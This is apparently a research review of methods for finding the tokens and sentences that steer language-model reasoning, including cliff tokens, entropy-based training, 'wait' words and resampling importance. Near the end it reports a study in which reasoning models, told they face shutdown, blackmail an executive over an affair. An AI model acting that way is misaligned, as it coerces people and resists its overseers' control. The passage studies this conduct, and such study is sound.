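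Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 traces. A model can also fail without a cliff, particularly when its chance of success is low from the start. On the AIME problems, for instance, the success probability of Llama-3.2-1B stayed below 5% throughout all 30 of its traces, so no single token could cause a large drop.

### How often would noise look like a cliff?

Suppose the success probability is one half both before and after a token. The difference between two estimates from 64 rollouts each then has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The token passes the test by chance if the later estimate has at least 16 fewer successes than the earlier one, which happens about 0.3% of the time. If the probability is 0.9 both before and after the token, this happens roughly 0.02% of the time.

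Because the method tests every token, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per test would produce about three false cliffs in a stretch of 1,000 tokens with a success probability near one half. Ko and colleagues use the same formula at each position and don't correct for the number of positions. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in such a stretch to about 5% would require a threshold of around 0.34. In a sensitivity check, they replaced the 0.1 in the formula with 0.2, which raised the highest possible threshold to 0.337 and reduced the number of cliffs from 709 to 202. Some of the 507 that disappeared were probably real but moderate falls.

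Another of their checks suggests that noise is common. To save computing time, they tried measuring the success probability only at every fourth token, which missed 59% of the cliffs. They attribute the misses to quick recoveries and other movements between measured points. But a real fall has no tendency to reverse, because the expected success probability after the next few tokens equals the present one. A false alarm usually disappears at the next measurement, since the new rollouts don't repeat the bad luck. Noise is therefore a more natural explanation, along with real falls so close to the threshold that a second measurement could land on either side of it.

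Bigelow and colleagues (2026) sampled enough continuations to remove most of the noise and found that single tokens shifted the answer distribution by at least 20 percentage points in 21 of 100 questions. They mostly missed these shifts when they measured only every 16 tokens.

### Deleting the token

To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues sampled 64 continuations from just before the first cliff token in each failed trace and 64 from just after it. The table gives the share of continuations that succeeded.

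| Model | GSM1K, token deleted | GSM1K, token kept | MATH500, token deleted | MATH500, token kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

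On GSM1K, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of attempts without the cliff token and 23% with it. The effect was clear for all three Llama models on both benchmarks. For the larger Qwen models, the effect was smaller and was measured on only four to nine traces per benchmark.

The method selects tokens whose first estimates showed a large fall, so some of those falls will be partly luck. The fresh continuations correct for this because they are a new sample. In the original estimates, every cliff was a fall of at least 18 points. In the new samples, the average fall was 23 points for the 242 failed traces with a cliff, but 11 points for the 116 successful ones. In nine successful MATH500 traces from Qwen3-4B, it was 1 point, so most of those cliffs were probably false alarms.

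Fresh sampling makes the average effect trustworthy, but the list of 709 still contains false alarms. These affect any statistic that Ko and colleagues calculate from the whole list, such as how many cliffs a trace has or what kinds they are. The deletion test also doesn't compare the listed tokens with others from the same traces. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) includes such a control for a different method, which finds critical tokens using paraphrased text. On 100 failed MATH solutions, replacing the critical tokens raised accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

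Ko and colleagues also compared their cliff tokens with Lin and colleagues' critical tokens by resampling from just before each. Resampling from before the cliff token succeeded more often in 18 of 19 combinations of model and benchmark. The definitions largely guarantee this, because the estimated success probability just before a cliff token is always at least 18%, while just before a critical token it may already be close to zero.

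### Many solutions with a cliff still succeed

Of the 358 traces with a cliff, 116 (32.4%) ended in the right answer. The share was 23% for Llama-3.2-1B and 52% for Qwen3-8B. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at correcting themselves.

The success probabilities measured just after the cliff already predict most of this. Averaged over all 358 traces, 37% of new continuations that kept the token were correct (28% for Llama-3.2-1B and 47% for Qwen3-8B). The original traces therefore recovered about as often as the new continuations did. False alarms, where the solution had nothing to recover from, may also explain part of the difference between models.

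Ko and colleagues also report that a cliff is not always the visible error, which matches what Lin and colleagues had found for critical tokens. In the factoring example, the wrong digit was both the cliff and the visible error, but a model can also become more likely to fail when it chooses a valid method that it often carries out badly.

### Deterministic, uncertain and sampled-off cliffs

Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types, according to how the model came to write the token:

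- At a deterministic cliff, the token was the model's top choice, with a probability above 99%.
- At an uncertain cliff, it was the top choice, but other tokens had a more substantial probability.
- At a sampled-off cliff, the random draw selected something other than the top choice.

In Qwen3-0.6B, 30% of cliffs were deterministic, 42% uncertain and 28% sampled-off. In Qwen3-8B, the shares were 48%, 34% and 18%. The Llama models changed in the same direction between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with the sampled-off share falling from about 60% to just over 50% and the deterministic share rising from around 10% to 20%. Taken at face value, larger models' failures come less from unlucky draws and more from confident mistakes.

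There is a serious problem with the deterministic type. Let q be the probability that the model writes the cliff token, and let p_other be the average success probability if it writes something else. Averaging over the two cases, as in the martingale formula, gives

p₋ = q p₊ + (1 − q) p_other.

Rearranging gives

p₋ − p₊ = (1 − q)(p_other − p₊) ≤ 1 − q.

If q is above 99%, the true fall is less than 1 percentage point. The test requires an estimated fall of at least 18 points, so deterministic cliffs must be false alarms or technical artefacts. An artefact could arise if, for example, the software tokenized the text differently when it restarted from a cut. A token that the model is almost certain to write can still be a mistake, but nearly all the rollouts that start just before it will contain that mistake too. The success probability must therefore have either fallen earlier, when the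 model wrote whatever made the mistake nearly inevitable, or been low from the start.

This gives a rough way to count the false alarms. In Ko and colleagues' figures for a looser cut-off, 245 of the 709 cliffs were at top-choice tokens with a probability above 90%, where the true fall can't be more than 10 points. Such tokens make up 75% to 86% of all the text, depending on the model. If noise is equally likely to affect every token, the less predictable tokens should add some more false alarms, for a total of about 300, or two in five cliffs. The estimated share of false alarms is highest for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and lowest for Llama-3.2-1B. The growing share of deterministic cliffs in larger models may therefore only mean that these models have fewer real cliffs, so false alarms make up more of the total.

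The same problem affects a finding about models of different sizes. Qwen3-0.6B would have chosen the same token as Qwen3-8B at 44 of the larger model's 46 deterministic cliffs. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign of a bias shared by the model family, but two related models will usually agree on any highly predictable token, harmful or not.

The evidence for sampled-off cliffs is much better. In Llama-3.2-1B, sampled-off tokens make up 3.6% of the text but 60% of the cliffs, and noise would not produce such a concentration. When Ko and colleagues replaced each of the 17 sampled-off cliffs in Qwen3-8B with the model's top choice, the probability of success rose in 15 cases. Sampling a single unlucky token can therefore turn a promising solution into a probable failure, at least in small models on mathematics problems.

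### Training on single tokens

If one token can do this much damage, training a model to avoid such tokens might make it more accurate. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. When the two texts are complete solutions, most of their tokens have little to do with which one was correct.

Microsoft's researchers used pivotal-token search to make pairs that differ in only one token, then trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). Its score rose from 77.1% to 80.5% on MATH, and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A more conventional round of DPO, without the pivotal-token pairs, reached 77.6% on MATH and 52.4% on GPQA. The two rounds used different questions and different kinds of pairs, so the comparison doesn't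 isolate the effect of targeting single tokens.

Lin and colleagues found a way to identify harmful tokens without rollouts at each position, which takes less compute. They trained one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then penalised tokens to which the second copy assigned much higher probability than the first did.

Ko and colleagues trained three models on cliffs from the GSM8K training problems. At each cliff, they tested the model's ten most likely tokens with 64 rollouts each and paired the cliff token with alternatives that did not cause a cliff. Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems changed as follows:

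| Model | Before training | Deterministic cliffs | Uncertain cliffs | Sampled-off cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Training on uncertain or sampled-off cliffs raised accuracy by 1 to 6 points and MATH500 scores by 1 to 4 points. Lin and colleagues' method gave similar gains on GSM8K but adjusted the model at 3 to 7 million token positions, while training on these cliffs adjusted it at 13,000 to 47,000. That comparison leaves out the rollouts needed to find the cliffs.

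Training on deterministic cliffs helped less and hardly changed the probability of those tokens. Ko and colleagues conclude that such strong preferences are hard to train away. But if most deterministic cliffs are false alarms, the model had little to learn from them.

The deterministic sets were also smaller. When Ko and colleagues trained on equal numbers of tokens, the advantage of the other two types shrank to about 1 point or less on GSM8K for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. For Llama-3.2-1B, the deterministic cliffs then gave the best GSM8K score, 41.5% against 40.7% and 40.2% for the other two types. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than avoiding harmful tokens, perhaps from extra training on this kind of problem.

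## Do uncertain tokens, or words such as "wait", mark the ones that matter?

Sampling rollouts at every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to find the tokens that matter with less compute. One is to use the model's uncertainty, since the model already computes a probability for every possible next token. Another is to search the trace for words such as "wait" and "however", which often come just before a change of approach.

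A token can matter in different senses. Replacing it may change the answer to the current problem, which researchers can test by sampling rollouts after the replacement. Training on it may make the model better at other problems, which takes a training experiment to establish. It may also be more common in correct traces than in wrong ones, which researchers can find by counting, though this doesn't show that the token causes correct answers.

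### Measuring uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is token entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, computed over the possible next tokens instead of the final answers.

| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 0.008 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.056 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.673 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 |
| Ten tokens with 10% each | 2.303 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities of all possible next tokens are before the model draws one, so it differs from the probability of the token drawn. A token with a probability of 1% may be the only alternative to a token with a probability of 99%, where the entropy is 0.056, or one of a hundred equally likely tokens, where the entropy is 4.6.

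*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that entropy sets an upper limit on how much the choice of token can reveal, on average, about whether the solution will succeed. A high-entropy choice may still reveal little or nothing. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. If one token leads to success 80% of the time and the other 20%, the choice provides 0.19 nats of information about the outcome. If both lead to success half the time, it provides none.

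The limit applies to an average, so a rare token can still greatly reduce the chance of success where entropy is low. Suppose a model writes the right digit 99% of the time and then has a 90% chance of success, but always fails after the wrong digit. In one attempt in a hundred, the wrong digit lowers the probability of success from 89% to zero, but a search for high-entropy tokens would miss it because the entropy is only 0.056.

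### Training on the most uncertain fifth

The strongest evidence that high-entropy tokens matter comes from training. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 split between two tokens. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

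Wang, Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. Training makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of wrong solutions less likely. Normally every token in a solution gets the same credit or blame, but the researchers ignored the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

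| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training the 8B model only on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. The advantage of training on the top 20% grew with model size. However, the 32B model's solutions also became about a quarter longer across six benchmarks, which may explain some of its gain. The method also did better on Llama-3.1-8B, but Wang, Yu and colleagues call this result less convincing because accuracy was so low.

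Part of the finding follows from how the training works. He and colleagues show that the push on a sampled token is proportional to one minus its probability. A token with a probability of 60% therefore gets 400 times the push of one with 99.9%, and leaving out the most predictable half of the text removes almost none of the total push. This doesn't explain why leaving out tokens improved the larger models. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that leaving them out helps the model keep exploring different solutions during training.

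They also varied the sampling temperature separately for the two groups of tokens. Raising it at the high-entropy positions did far less harm than raising it at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense. They take this as support for treating high-entropy tokens as forks. But the result also shows that the predictable tokens matter for the answer, since the solution suffers badly when the model gets them wrong.

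### Later training experiments

Two other groups compared the method with GRPO, a standard form of this training. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, updated the model either once or eight times on each batch of solutions. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, tested smaller models. Each study's scores are averages over a different set of mathematics benchmarks.

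| Study and model | GRPO, all tokens | Top fifth only |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, eight updates | 51.1% | 55.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, one update | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B, eight updates | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B, one update | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 17.9% |
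| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1% | 29.9% |

The gains of 4 to 5 points with eight updates are over plain GRPO, a weaker baseline than the one in the original study. Wang, Yu and colleagues had compared their method with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO that, among other changes, lets each update raise a token's probability further. When Huang and colleagues added only that change to GRPO, still with eight updates, they got 56.2% on the 14B model and 51.5% on the 32B model. Selecting tokens by entropy did no better than this. But they didn't test Qwen3-32B, where the original gain was largest, and they limited solutions to 8,192 tokens instead of 20,480. Their results cast doubt on a general 80/20 rule but don't refute the original result.

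Lv and colleagues propose an index that combines entropy with the probability of the token drawn, 1 + ln p / H. It is near one for a predictable token, zero for either token when two are equally likely, and strongly negative for a very surprising token. Training only on tokens in a middle range of the index beat GRPO by 2.1 to 3.3 points, but the upper end of that range differed between models. With it fixed at 0.9 for all of them, the gains were 0.5, 3.3 and 0.1 points. They used one random seed, so gains or losses of less than a point are weak evidence.

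He and colleagues further separated the tokens by whether the solution was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time and tested it on the 2024 AIME. With tokens from correct solutions, low-entropy training took 5.5 times as many steps as high-entropy training to reach the same accuracy. With tokens from wrong solutions, both kinds improved the model, but high-entropy training was about 1.5 times faster. High-entropy tokens thus seem more efficient to train on, though low-entropy tokens are still useful. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) still selects tokens by entropy, and suggests singling out the top tenth of each trace.

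### Synonyms, symbols and digits

High entropy is much weaker evidence that a token affects the answer. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, point out that a model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", which raises the entropy even though both lead to the same result. They therefore take the positions with the highest entropy, substitute other likely tokens and sample continuations. They count a position as a fork if, for at least one substitute, a large enough share of the continuations end in a different answer.

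They applied this to Qwen3-8B on a financial task, deciding whether two numbers in company documents refer to the same fact. In the best-performing version of the model, the forks included "different", "not" and "annual". In two versions trained differently, they were more often general words such as "but" and "because". The procedure removes harmless synonyms, but it doesn't test low-entropy positions, so it can't find forks there. It also doesn't compare continuations from alternative tokens with continuations from the original token. If the model often gives either of two answers regardless of the token at that position, many continuations will differ from the original answer anyway.

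Much of the variation at uncertain tokens seems to be harmless. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most tokens involved in planning a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning. Many of the rest reflect only different wording or differences in the details of a calculation.

Studies disagree about which tokens are most uncertain. Huang and colleagues found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly symbols and function words, such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. "Wait", "But" and "Perhaps" appeared instead among the 1% with the lowest probability, along with stray formatting. But *HTPO* (2026) repeated the count on more than a million tokens and again found words such as "however" and "since" among those with the highest entropy.

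Different counting methods probably explain much of this. *HTPO* and Wang, Yu and colleagues rank words by their average entropy, while Huang and colleagues count individual occurrences. Line breaks are so common that they can fill the top 1% of occurrences even if their average entropy is modest. Huang and colleagues also examined a base model at the start of training, whereas Wang, Yu and colleagues used a finished reasoning model. A word's entropy also isn't fixed, since *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that many word stems occur at both high and low entropy.

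Low probability may be a better guide than high entropy to which tokens matter in training. Huang and colleagues stopped training from suppressing improbable tokens, except for the least likely, which they treated as noise. The 14B model reached 60.2%, compared with 57.4% for GRPO. Protecting the highest-entropy tokens in the same way didn't help. The sampled-off cliffs in Llama-3.2-1B also suggest that low probability is the better guide for single answers.

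Entropy also fails to identify the text a model needs to state its answer. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which six open models from three families had to answer immediately from only part of a finished trace. Keeping the high-entropy sentences was no better than keeping random ones for any model, on either the 2025 AIME or a set of logic puzzles. Keeping the low-entropy sentences was slightly better than random in only two of the twelve comparisons.

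Among individual tokens, the low-entropy ones did beat a random selection on mathematics because they included digits. Digits tend to have low entropy because the model has few tokens to choose from when the context calls for a number. The researchers also gave each retained token the hidden state it had in the full trace. Numbers alone, which made up 10% to 20% of the trace, then almost restored the original accuracy on the 2025 AIME, while low-entropy tokens without the numbers did worse than random ones on MATH500. This experiment can't show which tokens steered the solution, because a word such as "however" may have turned the model toward the right approach and still be unnecessary once the results are written down.

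### "Wait" is more common in wrong solutions

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities of words at the start of each new paragraph in a trace. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in wrong ones, while "Therefore" averaged 4.1% in correct traces and 1.6% in wrong ones. Not every word was consistent across models. "The" was associated with correct answers in this model and wrong answers in QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model.

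Problem difficulty alone could explain the difference for "Wait" between correct and wrong traces, because the comparison pools traces from different problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 90% success rate and a 10% probability of "Wait", and half are hard, with a 30% success rate and a 30% probability of "Wait". Even if "Wait" is equally likely in correct and wrong attempts at the same problem, its probability will average 15% in the correct traces and 27.5% in the wrong ones.

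Hwang and colleagues also stopped traces at many points and measured how likely the model was to answer correctly if it had to answer immediately. In correct traces, this probability usually jumped at some point. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and a "wait" after it, when the model is mostly checking a result it already has, "recall". A "rethink" was about four times as likely to precede a large rise in the 32B DeepSeek model as in s1.1-32B, which had learned from only about 1,000 example traces. The word "wait" can therefore be a weaker sign of progress in one model than in another.

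### Removing and inserting reflection words

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, argue that words such as "wait" trap a model in repeated checking. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Wrong solutions contained twice as many reflection words as correct ones, but a model that writes until it reaches the limit will use more of most words. When they inserted one "wait" into solutions that had none, the probability of another over the next 20 tokens rose about a hundredfold. This is good evidence that writing "wait" makes the model more likely to repeat it, but they didn't measure how the insertion affected the answers.

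Banning "wait", "but", "maybe" and similar words shortened the solutions by 31% and left average accuracy on six benchmarks at 44%. Excessive reflection and running out of tokens accounted for 86% of failures before the ban and 37% after it. Since accuracy hardly changed, most of the solutions that no longer failed in these ways must have failed in others.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned a similar list of words in larger models, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

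| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16% and 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 26% and 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 16% and 14% |

With five attempts at each of 30 problems, a difference of 2 points is only three attempts, so the ban could have a moderate effect in either direction. The ban did more harm on some problems with images. Kimi-VL, a small model that reasons about pictures, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one benchmark. Banning the words also doesn't stop a model from checking its work. In one example, Qwen3-32B did so and discarded a false root without using any of them.

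Hwang and colleagues got a worse result when they banned the words associated with wrong answers. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the 32B DeepSeek model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, though it rose by 1 point for s1.1-32B. Words that accompany failure can evidently still be useful. But the lists for the two models that lost accuracy included words unrelated to reflection, such as "If" and "In", and QwQ's had "The" but not "Wait", so the losses may come from banning ordinary vocabulary.

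*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that when "wait" has a low probability, it often introduces a check that merely confirms what the model has already written. Blocking "wait" only in those cases shortened the solutions without reducing performance. Huang and colleagues, however, improved training by protecting low-probability tokens, including "wait". Both findings can be right, because a token that rarely changes the current answer may still help a model discover better solutions during training. To find out whether a particular "wait" changed an answer, researchers would have to sample rollouts with and without it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't include such a test.

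## Which sentences steer the rest of a solution?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how individual sentences affect the answer by sampling rollouts with and without them. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. From 1,000 MATH problems, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. This gave 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, and they sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence. They analysed only the part of each trace before the model settled on an answer, which they defined as more than 98% of rollouts agreeing.

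They also had GPT-4o sort the sentences by function. About 33% were calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% made plans and 14% expressed doubt or backtracked. This last type, which the paper calls "uncertainty management", includes most sentences that begin with "wait".

### Two measures of importance

An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times after each sentence. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the difference between the distributions of answers the model gives just before and just after it.

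Counterfactual importance uses complete rollouts instead. Let S be the original sentence and A the final answer when the model continues after S. The researchers also have the model continue from just before S, so that it writes some other sentence T and ends with an answer A′. They keep only the rollouts in which T differs in meaning from S, written T ≉ S, and compute

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ].

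D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p′(a) ln[p′(a)/p(a)], where p is the distribution of final answers after S, p′ is the distribution after a different sentence, and the sum runs over all final answers a. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose 90% of rollouts are right after S and 50% are right after a different sentence, and all the wrong rollouts give the same answer. The importance of S is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

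The filter is needed because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again. If nine in ten replacements meant the same as S, 86% of all the new rollouts would be right, and S would appear to change accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 40.

To compare meanings, Bogdan and colleagues use a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. That is the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different whatever they mean. The filter probably works badly for calculations. An embedding model gives "3 × 7 × 13" and "7 × 7 × 13" almost the same vector, so the filter may discard replacements in which the arithmetic went differently, which would make calculations seem less important than they are. The measure also becomes noisy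 when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter.

The two measures gave different rankings. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, while plans and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

### Counting the bits of 66666

One problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which would give 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

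In the correct trace, the model first got an answer of 20 bits, and its chance of success declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it suggested converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there, and the chance of success rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which is between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so in sentence 41 the model concluded that the number has 19 bits. It then noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the conversion and suggested that leading zeros might explain the difference.

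Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, but forcing the model to answer early did not reveal its role. The sentence contains no result, so a model that has to answer right after it has little to go on except the earlier 20. Forced answers can improve only after the model has written more of the conversion, so this method favours calculations. Resampling assigns high importance to the decision to convert the number, because the model usually does the arithmetic correctly once it has decided to convert. This route to the answer still requires the arithmetic, but the model would have written it anyway.

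The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. The two that led to the right answer both began converting the whole number. One of the other three stated that the first digit is 0110 in binary, which shows the leading zero, but the model still got the answer wrong. Five examples are very few, but they suggest that the method mattered more than the wording.

### How rare are the steps that matter?

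Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence helped or harmed. It can also be large when probability only moves between wrong answers. For example, if the right answer stays at 50% while two wrong answers go from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, the divergence is 0.42.

They instead measured how much each step, defined as a paragraph, changes the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer. For a correct trace, this is the change in success probability. They sampled 50 rollouts per step from small Qwen3 models, mostly with the long reasoning mode switched off. A step counts as consequential if the change is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 percentage points. Unlike the cliff-token test, their method for locating changes accounts for the number of positions in a trace. They set it to give a false alarm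 on only 2% of simulated traces with a constant probability.

Only 1.8% of the steps from Qwen3-1.7B were consequential, and even fewer were with the reasoning mode on. In correct traces without that mode, uncertainty management and self-checking were most often consequential, which partly supports Bogdan and colleagues. With the mode on, the top types were calculations and uncertainty management. A 1.7-billion-parameter model probably makes more arithmetic errors than a 14-billion one, so getting a calculation right changes its chances of success more. Calculations may also have ranked higher because there was no embedding filter.

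The two measures also differ in what they compare a sentence with. Counterfactual importance compares it with alternatives that mean something else, even if the model hardly ever writes them. Du and colleagues compare it with whatever the model usually writes at that point, so a sentence that appears in 99% of rollouts scores almost zero. Their measure is better for explaining why two attempts at the same problem end differently, because a sentence that nearly every attempt contains can't account for the difference.

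A sentence's type is a weak predictor of its effect. In one geometry solution, two steps began "Alternatively, maybe" and raised the possibility of a mistake. The first, about the problem setup, changed nothing. The second, about the coordinates of a point, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the correct answer from 52% to 94%.

### Receiver heads and attention suppression

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. Each attention layer contains several heads, which can each attend to different parts of the text. For each of the 14B model's 1,920 heads, the researchers calculated how much attention every sentence received from text at least four sentences later. They then computed the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest. They call heads with high kurtosis receiver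 heads.

These heads directed most attention to plans, uncertainty management and self-checking, and little to calculations. This only partly matches the resampling results, in which self-checking had low importance. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads also had a correlation of 0.45. A sentence's position also affects its score, because later sentences compete with more earlier text for attention but are closer to the sentences that could attend to them.

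To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers disabled them on 32 problems that the model solved 64% of the time. Disabling 128 of them did not significantly change accuracy. With 512 disabled, accuracy fell to 28%, compared with 37% when they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. The difference is statistically significant, but it appeared only after they had disabled over a quarter of the model's heads. The experiment also doesn't establish that receiver heads work by carrying information from the important sentences.

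The other internal method, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence while leaving the rest of the trace in place. The researchers measure how much the predicted token probabilities change in each later sentence, which captures the direct effect of one sentence on another. In the 66666 trace, the method linked the calculated value 419,430 to the later decision to check it and to the confirmation that it was right. However, models don't run with blocked sentences in normal use, so some of the changes may come from the unusual input.

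For comparison, Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure how much each sentence raises or lowers the chance that a given later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears. The results agreed weakly with both internal methods:

| Comparison with resampling | Mean rank correlation | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention | 0.22 | 18 of 20 |
| Attention suppression | 0.20 | 19 of 20 |
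| Attention suppression, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | not given |

A rank correlation of 0.2 means that the two methods order a random pair of items the same way roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also includes indirect effects and is noisy. With 100 rollouts on one side and about 50 on the other, the standard error of an effect can reach 9 percentage points, while the effects the paper highlights in one trace range from about 6 to 43 points.

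The correlations' consistent sign across traces is good evidence that the methods have something in common. Distance could explain part of this agreement, if nearby sentences affect each other more by every measure. The correlations are too low for receiver heads or suppression to replace resampling in picking out particular sentences. They also concern effects on later sentences, so they don't test whether a sentence changes the final answer. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a LessWrong post on simulated verdicts in court cases, found little overlap between importance measures, though it used different models for different measures.

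### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a single sentence can make its idea look unimportant only because the idea returns later. For example, a model that doesn't propose converting to decimal in sentence 13 may still do so in sentence 15. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call this tendency resilience and measure it in *Thought Branches*. After replacing a sentence, they search the new continuation for the closest match to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point and search again. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

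They also define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where no similar sentence appears at the original position or anywhere later:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ],

where i is the position of S and T_j is the new sentence at position j.

The researchers tested both measures on decisions instead of mathematics. In their main scenario, an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. The researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation survived only about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was just 0.001 to 0.003. Plans had higher counterfactual++ importance, although the ordinary counterfactual measure had shown little difference between the sentence types.

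The stricter measure partly guarantees the result for plans. It keeps only rollouts in which no plan to threaten the executive ever appears, and these seldom end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to drop the idea. Keeping only mathematics rollouts that never mention a calculation leading to the right answer would create the same problem. The finding on self-preservation is harder to explain this way, because removing sentences about self-preservation made almost no difference even under the stricter measure. However, this finding covers only what the models wrote, and a goal could influence a decision without appearing in the text.

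### Inserting text that the model wouldn't write

In many experiments on reasoning traces, researchers insert a sentence they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues call this an off-policy edit, because the model probably wouldn't have written that sentence at that point. They also call an edit off-policy if the sentence comes from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For an on-policy edit, they sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those that express the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

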